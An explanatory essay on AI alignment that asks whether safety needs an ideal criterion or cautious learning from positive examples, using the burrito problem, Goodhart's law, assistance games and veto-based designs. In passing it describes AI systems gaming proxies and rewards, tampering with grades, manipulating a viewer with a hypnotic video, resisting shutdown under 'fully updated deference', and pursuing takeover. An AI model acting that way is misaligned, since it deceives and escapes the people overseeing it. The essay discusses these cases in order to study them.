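# Whether safe AI behavior needs an ideal criterion or only confident positive examples

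## Two ways to tell an AI what is acceptable

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, so designers need a way to convey which actions and results are acceptable. One way is to give the system a complete account of what is good, or a means of learning one, and have it find whatever scores best. The other is to show it clear examples of acceptable behavior and have it act only when a new case closely resembles them, and otherwise stop or ask. Researchers disagree about which of these could keep a very capable system safe, and about whether it would be enough to optimize an imperfect target only mildly.

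### The burrito problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the choice with the burrito problem. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes an advanced AI that has to make a real burrito, not just something that looks like one, and a person must be able to eat it safely. For guidance, the AI gets five burritos and five other objects, all labeled and none containing poison.

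Because no labeled object was poisonous, the labels give the AI no reason to treat poison as relevant. The simplest rule that sorts the ten objects correctly might accept anything burrito-shaped that consists mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and botulinum toxin would pass. The designers could add bad examples, but each one helps only with a danger that somebody thought of beforehand. If they label a burrito laced with botulinum as bad, the AI might avoid botulinum and still accept ricin. If they add ricin, it might still accept radioactive iodine-131.

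One approach is to write down everything that makes a burrito good, or have the AI learn it, and then have the AI make the best burrito by that standard. The standard would have to cover taste, temperature, and every substance that could hurt the diner, including substances no cook has encountered. With a complete standard, the AI can invent burritos better than any that people have made, but if the standard leaves something out, the AI may make a burrito that tastes superb and kills the diner.

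The other response is to make only burritos that closely resemble the five. Nobody has to list the poisons, because burritos from an ordinary kitchen contain none, and a sixth with matching ingredients and preparation should contain none either. Yudkowsky calls a rule that is simple but accepts as little as possible a conservative concept. The rule can't require exact molecular copies, or the AI could make nothing at all. It also has to compare the burritos themselves, since a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a photograph.

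### Terms

A *criterion* is a rule or function that gives every possible action or outcome a score or a verdict. An *ideal criterion* is right in every case, even for burritos that only a nanotechnology lab could assemble. The five burritos are *positive examples*, cases that people know are acceptable and present to the learner as acceptable.

A learner makes a *false positive* when it accepts a poisoned burrito, and a *false negative* when it rejects a harmless one, for example because the filling is sweet potato and none of the five had any. A false positive can kill someone, while a false negative only means a missed lunch, and this difference is much of the appeal of working from close matches.

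A system that is unsure can also *abstain*, that is, decline to act or answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, formalize this with a pair of functions. The classifier $f$ labels each case $x$, and a selection function $g$ returns 1 to let the label stand or 0 to replace it with "don't know". *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the label stands, $\phi = E[g(x)]$. The error rate on those cases is the selective risk,

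$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Suppose a system inspects 100 burritos, gives a verdict on 60 and gets 3 of those wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 5%. It can usually lower the risk by abstaining more, though a system that always abstains feeds nobody. Both figures hold only for the mix of cases behind them. A burrito unlike anything in training is *out of distribution*, and a low error rate on ordinary burritos guarantees little about it.

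A *base distribution* is a trusted source of ordinary actions. For example, it could be all the burritos that human cooks make, weighted by how often they make each kind. A burrito drawn at random from this distribution will almost always be edible, though seldom remarkable.

### Goodhart's law

Nobody has an ideal criterion for burritos or for human affairs, so designers use a *proxy*, which is a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a judge's rating after looking at the burrito. Proxies tend to work well until someone optimizes them. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure from people who use it for control (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019, *Embedded Agency*). The more familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example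 of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Such a scheme weakens whatever connection there was between lines written and useful work.

A small calculation shows how a proxy that seems good can fail. The numbers come from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), but burritos replace the language model outputs. A kitchen makes three kinds of burrito, and the rating weights true acceptability at 0.6 and looks at 0.4.

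| Burrito | Share of the kitchen's output | True acceptability | Looks | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Beef | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Glazed | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Over the kitchen's normal output, the rating tracks true acceptability well, with a correlation of about 0.88. But a system that always picks the highest rating serves the glazed burrito every time, which has an acceptability of 0.4, compared with an average of 0.74 for a random draw from the kitchen. The designers would have had little warning of this, because the glazed burrito hardly appears in their data.

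Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is noisy, so choosing the highest score selects partly for luck, as when a coach recruits basketball players by height alone. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range of cases in which the proxy and the goal went together. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but changing the proxy doesn't affect the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy. The extremal mechanism is the main worry for the burrito, and it is hard to anticipate because weak optimization may never reach the cases where the proxy fails.

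*Goodhart's Curse* concedes that if proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet and will probably be very good. According to a result that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes, optimizing the proxy works less well as the gap between proxy and goal becomes heavier-tailed, which means that extreme gaps become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. At some point, proxy and goal are no longer correlated among the top-scoring options, and more optimization is useless. If the tails are even heavier, the correlation turns negative and more optimization does harm.

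Developers still train current language models on proxies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones: a learned model of which answers people prefer, the judgments of another AI, and automatic checkers such as unit tests. Even a checker leaves things out, since one that rewards a correct final answer gives no credit for the sound reasoning behind it. When developers train on human preferences, they commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference model, which makes the reference model a kind of base distribution.

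*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment with legal reasoning models in which a proxy that rewarded surface features of the text rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. Optimizing the proxy was therefore useless rather than harmful, at least by the experiment's own measure of true reward.

### Whether the criterion exists, is known, or is the target

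Demski and Garrabrant point out that none of these failures would arise if a system directly optimized what people want. This might suggest that safety requires an ideal criterion, which could mean that the criterion must exist, that the AI must know it, or that the AI must optimize it. People who argue about the matter often switch between these meanings.

Moral philosophers have long distinguished the existence of a criterion from its use. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. Critics object that nobody could calculate all the consequences of an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out the usual reply, which is that nobody has to, because the principle is a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure. Similarly, the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but an investor may do best to buy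 an index fund and stop thinking about it. The criterion is still useful because people can use it to compare decision procedures and improve them. A cook can follow recipes without knowing toxicology, but toxicology explains why the recipes are safe. The existence of a criterion is not certain either. Some consequentialists think that certain values cannot be compared, and in that case no single function ranks every outcome.

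Even an AI that knows its target perfectly can have the wrong target. *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes people's true values, V, from the formal target that designers give the AI, T, and from the AI's current estimate of that target, U. If T is "whatever the health inspector would approve", more study brings U closer to T, but it doesn't help with a toxin that the inspector cannot detect, because there T itself differs from V.

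Another option is to consult a criterion that nobody has written down. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this in *It seems critical to distin...* (Christiano, 2016), a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal. He felt "hopeless" about an AI that must generalize the concept of a burrito in the intended way. He had more hope for defining a burrito as whatever a burrito judge, some process that people can actually run, would accept given enough time. This puzzled Yudkowsky, to whom it seemed much simpler to generalize conservatively from sample burritos than to define an "ideal criterion", which would seem to need a theory of what idealized human advisers would conclude about every poison they could detect. Christiano replied that the crux was how powerful the judge must be. If it needs only modestly more power than the burrito maker, people could run it on about 1% of the burritos and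 give it 50 times the maker's resources. He agreed that the judge would be hard to build if it must be extremely powerful.

How much the AI must know may depend on how hard it optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes that a true reward function exists and studies an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a fixed proxy for that function. Under the paper's conditions, the outcome will on average fall below a safety threshold unless the proxy carries a prohibitive amount of information about the true rewards. These conditions are strong. In the main theorem, the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe is no evidence about any other. An extension lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. The paper also proves that, under a fairly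 weak condition, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy combined with some limited degree of optimization beats the best the agent could do in complete ignorance. The theorem doesn't show how to find that degree.

### Three positions

Some researchers hold that a safe AI needs a nearly complete criterion of what people value, because a capable system will face choices that no set of examples settles. Others hold that clear positive examples are enough if the AI acts only on close matches and otherwise abstains. An intermediate view is that an imperfect criterion is enough if the AI optimizes it mildly, for instance by quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains this as choosing at random among the top few percent of actions in a base distribution. In the three-burrito kitchen, even a random pick from the top-rated half of the output would be the glazed burrito only 4%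 of the time, and its average acceptability would be 0.88.

The positions disagree about whether positive examples alone, be it five good burritos or five million, can determine what is "safe to eat". They also disagree about confidence, since the safety of an AI that abstains when unsure depends on how well it can tell when it is unsure. A third disagreement is about strong optimization. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful search among the burritos that count as close matches might still find a dangerous one, if the definition of a close match includes any. Finally, they disagree about how much caution limits what an AI can do. Marklund and colleagues see the promise of very capable AI in doing things that people do not know how to do, such as curing cancer, and nobody can supply positive examples of a cure that does not exist yet.

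## The case that a safe AI must know nearly all of what people value

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who co-founded the Oxford startup Aligned AI, doubt that examples and caution can keep a powerful AI safe. They argue that such an AI needs value extrapolation, the ability to extend people's values from situations where they are clear to situations where they are not. In March 2022 Armstrong repeated the company's view that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment.

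### Where present preferences run out

A powerful AI cannot avoid affecting the world. Even its smallest actions have chaotic effects on the weather and on who meets whom. Its designers would like to rule out only the effects that are large or dangerous, but physical measurements alone don't identify these. Armstrong imagines an AI whose work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing every human would displace trivially little mass in comparison, so an AI that minimized only physical impact might do it to correct the orbits. To recognize that this is absurd, the AI has to know that people care about survival and hardly at all about orbits in the distant future.

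The next premise is that a powerful AI will bring about situations in which people's present preferences give no clear answer. Armstrong calls these situations morally underdefined. Suppose engineers learn to copy human minds into computers, which would end death, but each copy loses its memories after a year and can only look them up as recordings. Nobody has worked out whether that is a good trade-off. Political history has milder cases. When the southern states seceded, the US Constitution was unclear about whether the president could stop them. Abraham Lincoln claimed war powers to do so, while the previous president had held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it, and both could cite precedents.

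In such cases, extending people's values wrongly could be disastrous, since a huge good may be at stake against a huge harm. The AI can't just avoid unfamiliar situations, because it has to estimate how bad they would be to know which ones to avoid. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that safety requires value extrapolation. They call it almost sufficient because an AI that extrapolated well could work out the rest of human values from incomplete data, so nobody would have to write down an ideal criterion.

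AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, describes an AI that gets a reward for images labeled "happy". In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has the word "sad". Later, the AI becomes able to change the writing, so the word no longer has to match the expression. The reward could now be for smiling faces or for the word "happy", and maximizing the wrong one yields miserable faces captioned "happy". Armstrong's team built a benchmark in which the AI has to notice when the two features stop matching and generate several possible meanings of the reward.

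Armstrong's favorite moral example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, an extension its writers did not intend. But he does not think human values have a true essence to discover, and he says no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail. Some concepts have more than one legitimate successor. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat. If values are like this, extending them "correctly" can only mean extending them in some way people would find acceptable, which is a lower bar than finding the one right answer.

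Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepted that any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values, but he thought this a very weak conclusion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of it, possibly more than he did. He saw no reason to conclude that a safe AI must contain nearly all of it, since an AI could do what a well-motivated human assistant would do. Armstrong asked about an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs gets deployed, when both would lead to unfamiliar situations. Shah answered that the AI should describe the two possibilities to people and ask which they prefer. If their answer would depend on how it asked, it should ask them how they want to be asked, and if that failed too, it could choose at random. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, would have the AI act only on plans that pass several tests of acceptability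 and otherwise do nothing.

Armstrong and Gorman then conceded that an AI could be aligned without knowing all human values if it knew enough to deduce the ones it needed. But they thought both cautious proposals would need more of this knowledge than their authors assumed.

### The hypnotic video

Their objection to Byrnes's proposal concerns an AI that uses methods and pursues results that typical people would judge good, and does nothing if the risk of anything weird is too high. In their example, this AI makes a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable. The video looks ordinary, but its color scheme hypnotizes that particular viewer. The AI used its superhuman knowledge of how people react to choose these colors for this effect from among many ordinary-looking ones. An observer sees only a normal video and a persuaded viewer. In effect, the proposal lets the AI do anything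 whose methods and results look normal to a human.

Byrnes replied that this depends on who does the checking. In one design, people grade how helpful and norm-following the AI's actions are, and training rewards high grades. He agreed that this would probably produce an AI that only appears helpful, or one that tampers with the grades, though he had "a shred of hope" for it if researchers became much better at reading an AI's internal workings. He had in mind an AI that learns the human concept of being helpful and norm-following and compares each plan with that concept, using everything it knows about the plan. If it had chosen the colors because they hypnotize, it would recognize this and reject the plan.

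This answers much of the objection, since the trick relied on the human judge knowing less than the AI. It still requires the AI's concept of helpfulness to correctly classify a kind of influence no human has ever used, which is a small case of value extrapolation. The check could also fail if the AI had learned only that these colors work on this viewer, but not why.

### Knowing when to ask

Armstrong and Gorman thought Shah's proposal was potentially powerful, like informed consent on a larger scale, but they pointed out that a hostile AI could obey a rule about asking people questions and still defeat the rule's purpose. Even an AI whose only goal was to follow the rule might fill the universe with artificial people who constantly gave it feedback. The AI therefore has to be well-motivated, and they argued that this takes a lot of knowledge about values. "Shall I move six centimeters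 to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. An AI that asked about every movement would be useless, so it has to know that cats matter in order to know when to ask. It also has to phrase its questions so that they draw out what people really prefer, and notice when an answer depends on the phrasing. All this is much easier for an AI that already knows people's extrapolated values.

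Shah replied that a human, Alice, could do all of this for Bob without knowing Bob's extrapolated values, and could even do it for an alien. She would make mistakes, but presumably not existentially catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very strange values, such as holding that the worst possible universe is one in which anyone ever says a certain word. Armstrong doubted that Alice could help a sufficiently alien being, because without a theory of its mind she would project human assumptions onto whatever it said and did. Shah answered that she should then learn that theory first and be very conservative until she had.

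Shah has the stronger argument about "nearly all", because a working theory of someone's mind is far less than a complete account of what they value. But Alice can "be very conservative" only if she can already tell which acts are safe, and even talking is risky with the alien who dreads one word. Her caution works if the worst outcomes are bad for most kinds of mind and easy to recognize in advance. For an AI that serves humans, death and the permanent loss of control are plausibly such outcomes.

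The researcher Wei Dai put a harder case to Shah. A user's friend, who may be under the influence of a hostile AI, sends the user a new moral argument that bears on a decision. Shah thought the user's own AI should explain its worry and then let the user decide. He hoped it could recognize an argument optimized for persuasion, and Dai asked how anyone would train it to do that. Shah regarded this failure as different from ignorance of the user's values, since the AI knows the user doesn't want to be manipulated but may still be unable to prevent it. His example of such ignorance was an AI that injects someone with heroin because it predicts that the person will then want more.

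### What happens to the things left out

An incomplete criterion can also do harm in familiar situations. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by $L$ attributes, each of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so the attributes compete, and each has a minimum value. The designers give the AI a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum there. Otherwise the AI could still raise its score by reducing a missing attribute and using the freed resources to increase one in the proxy.

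Suppose a care home has 100 staff hours a day to divide between physical care and keeping residents company. The benefit to residents is $\sqrt{\text{care}} + \sqrt{\text{company}}$, so each extra hour of either helps less than the one before. An AI manages the schedule using a proxy that counts only hours of physical care.

| Hours of care (the proxy) | Hours of company | Benefit to residents |
|---|---|---|
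| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

When the AI moves the first 30 hours, the residents are better off, because they were getting too little care. Moving the next 30 cancels that gain, and by the end nobody talks to the residents at all, even though the proxy has risen throughout.

Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always a disaster. In the care home, the benefit never falls below 10, because company cannot fall below zero hours. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The paper simulates a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community.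 The system optimizes two of them, and whichever two the designers choose, users eventually end up worse off than they started.

This seems to support Armstrong and Gorman, because one missing attribute is enough to cause trouble. But the theorems concern a proxy that never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to avoid the problem. If the AI could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitable proxy would be safe to optimize, but it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has written down. In the care home, this would also leave no room for improvement, since every hour is already in use. People could instead keep revising the proxy, telling the AI to increase whatever matters most at the margin and stopping it when the balance changes, which in the care home happens at 50 hours each. This works if the AI wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for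 people to keep up, and doesn't interfere with their revisions.

Marklund and colleagues, whose theorem also concerns a fixed proxy, explain why designers could hardly complete one in advance. Their lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must carry has the form

$$\frac{1}{p}\times d.$$

Here $d$ grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The other term, $p$, is the highest average chance, for any single outcome, that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried. The average is taken over the environments the AI might face. If $p$ is one in a million, the designer needs roughly a million safe outcomes, since most will turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, a single outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and test results, and might take terabytes to specify. One proposed solution is for the AI to keep learning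 what people want while it acts.

### Learning the criterion from people

In that case, the designers only have to point the AI at the criterion. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley developed this idea as the assistance game. The AI's goal is to maximize a person's utility function, a numerical scale of how good each outcome is for that person, but the AI isn't told what the function is and has to infer it from what the person does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a babysitting robot that usually takes the children to the park on Saturdays. Today the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed goal would try to get past her, but in an assistance game her behavior is evidence that she doesn't want the children to go.

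This uncertainty can also give an AI a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to someone and a 40% chance of being worth −20, and the person knows which it is. If the AI goes ahead, the average result is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$. If it shuts itself down, the result is 0. If it announces the plan and lets the person switch it off, the person will do so only in the bad case, and the average is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

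MIRI objects that the advantage lasts only as long as the person knows something that the AI doesn't, and calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The AI might do better still by resisting shutdown, learning everything it can from people and then acting on its own. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that is certain it wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color, but uncertain what that color is. People try to shut it down and point out this uncertainty. It asks them for the color, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

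Russell replied that this could happen only if the designers had given the AI a prior, a set of starting beliefs, in which every goal except paperclips had zero probability. With a reasonable prior, the AI would act cautiously and ask permission as it learned. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. It could foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. He said that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that is safe to leave in charge but won't let anyone turn it off.

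They did agree that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves. Russell compared this to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number and writing down an algorithm for square roots instead. The assistance game therefore removes the need to write out the criterion. But if the objection is right, the rule for learning the criterion has to be correct from the start, because the AI may eventually refuse to let anyone fix that rule.

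### How exact the criterion has to be

Russell also argued that a small error needn't matter much. If an AI maximized a function that was 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve by themselves. But he measured the error by its results, and designers can see only the criterion. The care home's proxy omitted only one item, and strong optimization left the residents with no company at all.

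In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce good behavior in training. At least one will probably be insatiable, they argue, so the AI will always want more matter and energy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees behind this argument the more general claim that an AI's values must be exactly right, because extreme optimization of slightly wrong values leads to a world that is almost worthless by human standards.

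Carlsmith accepts that an AI must know nearly all of what people value if it pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can and takes no correction, but he denies that anyone needs to build one. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown. Such a refusal applies to the AI's current action. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't lie now, even if it means telling five lies later, and an AI could follow instructions in the same way, without trying to maximize obedience over the whole future. It would then need to be reliable enough on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Some image classifiers are reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data, although they make mistakes that no human would make. Designers can also limit how many dangerous options the AI encounters. Yudkowsky and Soares assume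 that taking over the world would have almost no downside for the AI, so the slightest ambition would be enough to make it try. If success were doubtful, its aversion to failure or to the methods involved could outweigh that ambition.

The analogy with image classifiers is limited because a single successful takeover could be permanent, while a mislabeled cat does little damage. Carlsmith worries about whether good behavior will carry over to dangerous situations on the first try. He also expects people to want AIs that pursue long-term results when told to, which would give those AIs a reason to look for gaps in any rule. For example, an AI told to make money and obey the law has a reason to look for profitable acts that are as harmful as those it recognizes as illegal but that its understanding of the law doesn't cover. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such an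 AI could be safe, but he still thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power. If people have to do this with early systems, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement.

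## The case for acting only on clear positive examples

Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently powerful AI with slightly wrong values to be fatal, but he has also worked on a more modest system. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is about an AI that does limited jobs for its users, such as painting every car on Earth pink, and then stops. This AI has to know what its users mean by a pink car, and it mustn't run people over on the way or choose poisonous paint because it is cheaper, but it doesn't have to know what a good world looks like. One of Yudkowsky's suggestions is to teach it with conservative concepts.

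### Simple and narrow rules

Arbital explains conservative concepts with a guessing game. A learner trying to identify a category of numbers asks about seven of them and finds out that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also admits −1 and 9<sup>999</sup>, which resemble 3 and 19 only in being odd. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is almost as simple and much narrower. "Primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still and a little more complicated. The narrowest rule is "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which would stop the learner from ever accepting a new number. A conservative learner picks one of the two rules in the middle.

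The same choice came up in an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of what to bring about. If the AI learns the simplest concept that fits, it might fill the world with molecule-sized smiley faces, since it can make far more of those than real ones. If it learns a conservative concept, it might accept only smiles on living people who feel pleasure. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this a solution, because the AI could still produce those smiles by giving people heroin.

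Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, imagine an AI that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. They want it to make a fairly average screwdriver, even though a tiny one would be cheaper. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, tiny ones may qualify. If the concept is as narrow as possible, the AI may report that it can't make any screwdrivers, because it can't copy one of the 10,000 exactly. People would call some concepts between these extremes conservative, but Taylor et al. are unsure whether those concepts have anything else in common.

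### When the examples favor a narrow rule

Research on human learning offers one reason to prefer narrow rules. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, wanted to explain how people can learn a concept from a few positive examples. He assumes that someone draws the examples at random from the concept. If the concept were all 50 odd numbers up to 99, there would be only 1 chance in 625 that four random draws would all be below 20. If a hypothesis $h$ admits $|h|$ numbers, each has a chance of $1/|h|$ on every draw, so the likelihood of $n$ examples $X$ is

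$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

as long as $h$ admits all of them, and 0 otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Among the hypotheses that fit, smaller ones are more likely, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The size principle alone would always select the bare list of examples, since no rule that fits the examples can cover fewer cases. The learner therefore also needs a prior that favors simple rules. A prior is the learner's degree of belief in each rule before it sees any examples, and Bayes' theorem multiplies it by the likelihood. The prior weights in this table are invented for illustration.

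| Rule | Numbers admitted | Likelihood of the four examples | Prior weight | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers up to 99 | 50 | 0.00000016 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.00015 | 1/10 | 38% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.00042 | 1/20 | 52% |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.0039 | 1/1,000 | 10% |

The bare list has about nine times the likelihood of the primes, but its low prior more than cancels this. In Tenenbaum's model, the learner can judge a new number without choosing one rule, by adding up the probabilities of all the rules that admit it. This gives 90% for 7, 38% for 9 and 0.4% for 21.

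These results depend heavily on the prior. If the bare list had a weight of 1/100, it would be the most probable hypothesis, at 52%, and the learner would think that 7 probably doesn't belong. Emma Borhanian, commenting on Yudkowsky's version of the example, asked whether the list is really more complex than "all primes between 3 and 19", given that the learner also has to define a prime. This objection is fair for four numbers, but it weakens as examples accumulate, because the list gets longer while the definition of a prime stays the same. Any reasonable definition of a screwdriver is shorter than a list of 10,000 detailed scans.

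Tenenbaum tested the model on six people. They saw between 2 and 50 dots on a screen, each standing for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol, and guessed the rectangle that the dots came from. Their rectangles extended well beyond the dots when the dots were few and widely spread, and were much tighter when there were many. The model fitted these guesses well, but a rule of always choosing the smallest rectangle that contains the dots did not, because that rectangle never extends beyond them.

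The size principle applies only if the examples are random draws from the concept. In Yudkowsky's game they aren't, because the learner chooses which numbers to ask about. Tenenbaum points out that every rule that fits is then equally likely to produce the answers, so only the prior matters. With the weights in the table, "all odd numbers" would have a probability of 87%. The five burritos are not random draws from all safe burritos either, because they come from whichever kitchens happened to make them. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, which tries to formalize the burrito problem, rejects a similar assumption as "overly strong". The examples may therefore give little reason to prefer the narrow rule.

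### Whether this is only a cautious classifier

The other reason is that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Some commenters on Arbital thought a conservative concept was just an ordinary classifier, kept simple and heavily penalized for false positives. One wrote a formula in which a false positive counts 100 times as much as a false negative. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives. He thought the difficulty was that the training data might be ambiguous in ways the designers didn't know about.

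The number game supports him. All four rules sort the seven labeled numbers perfectly, so none has any false positives, and raising the penalty from 100 to a million changes nothing. The preference for simplicity then leads to "all odd numbers". For the same reason, no penalty will keep botulinum out of the burrito if none of the labeled objects contains it.

But the critics could apply the penalty to the learner's expected mistakes on new numbers. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative. If a number belongs with probability $p$, the expected penalty is $100(1-p)$ for accepting it and $p$ for rejecting it, so the learner should accept it only if $p$ is above 100/101, or about 99%. When the learner chooses the questions, the priors in the table give probabilities of 99.9% for 7, 95.6% for 9 and 86.9% for 21. Of the new numbers, it accepts only 7, 11 and 17.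 In effect it follows the rule "primes from 3 to 19", even though it assigns a much higher probability to "all odd numbers".

A cautious classifier can therefore learn a conservative concept, as long as it considers every rule consistent with the labels. Taylor et al. suggest a similar definition, in which the concept consists of the unambiguously positive cases. But a learner that has never considered the rule "contains no toxins" will confidently accept the poisoned burrito, however large the penalty. A learner can also be too cautious. If the four examples had been random draws, 7 would have a probability of only 90%, and the same penalty would make the learner accept only the listed examples.

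### Ordinary means

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be conservative about its methods as well as its results. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build nanomachines to assemble one. Similarly, suppose an AI has watched people play a computer game in which their characters stay on the ground, and it now has to move a box across a room. A conservative plan would keep its character on the ground too, even if the character can fly. The restriction might also catch mistakes elsewhere in the design. If a loophole gave the AI the goal of turning all nearby matter into pink cars, its plan would probably include a step like taking stars apart, which is unlike anything people have approved.

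Sometimes an unusual step is best. For example, nanomachines might be the only way to make a burrito without some serious side effect. The AI could flag that step and ask its user before going ahead, although this depends on the user understanding it. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a stricter form of approval for consequential actions, such as large transactions or firing someone. The person approving the action would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. Someone would still have to define "consequential", just as Yudkowsky's planner needs a definition of "ordinary" without loopholes.

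### Vetoes and doing nothing

In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes models a cautious AI on a good personal assistant. He imagines an assistant called Ahmed who is generally trying to help him. When Ahmed is confused or torn about what to do, Byrnes would want him to do only things that Ahmed considers clearly good in every respect or, better, to stop and ask.

Byrnes thinks designers could detect when an AI that works somewhat like the human brain is confused or conflicted. The AI is confused when two of its well-tested models of the world make opposite predictions. It is conflicted when one part of a plan seems very good to it and another part seems very bad. Suppose a plan has four parts that the AI values at 9, 8, 7 and −6. The average is 4.5, so an AI that went by the average would carry out the plan. Byrnes would have the AI value a plan by its worst part, in this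 case −6, so that one bad part is enough to rule it out.

In a later exchange with Armstrong, Byrnes described the vetoes in more detail. The AI may take an action only if the action matches each of several descriptions at less than 1%, such as "I'm causing destruction", "the supervisor wouldn't like this" and "I'm changing my own motivation and control systems". If no action passes, the AI does nothing, which its designers build in as an always acceptable option. People would then have to keep it away from work where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car or running the electric grid.

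An AI like this might never do anything. Suppose it has 50 such tests, and a harmless action has an independent 2% chance of failing each one. About 64% of harmless actions would fail at least one test. Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't know how to set the thresholds. To avoid paralysis, he wants the AI to look for evidence that a blocked plan is acceptable, usually by asking. It might do this if, for example, it found a way to stop global warming that also matched "push the world into uncharted territory".

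If the AI asks a person about a plan, it could phrase the question to get the answer it wants. Byrnes suggests instead that the AI only be able to press a button that sends a person a record of what is going on inside it. The person would study the record and, if the plan seemed fine, edit the AI's motivations to allow it. This would keep the AI from slanting the question, but it requires tools for reading an AI's internal workings that may not exist yet. The AI would also have to like having these safeguards, or it might try to get around them.

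### What a supervisor would approve of

Byrnes's second test, about what the supervisor wouldn't like, is close to an older proposal by Paul Christiano. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer called Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If they play chess together, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best moves.

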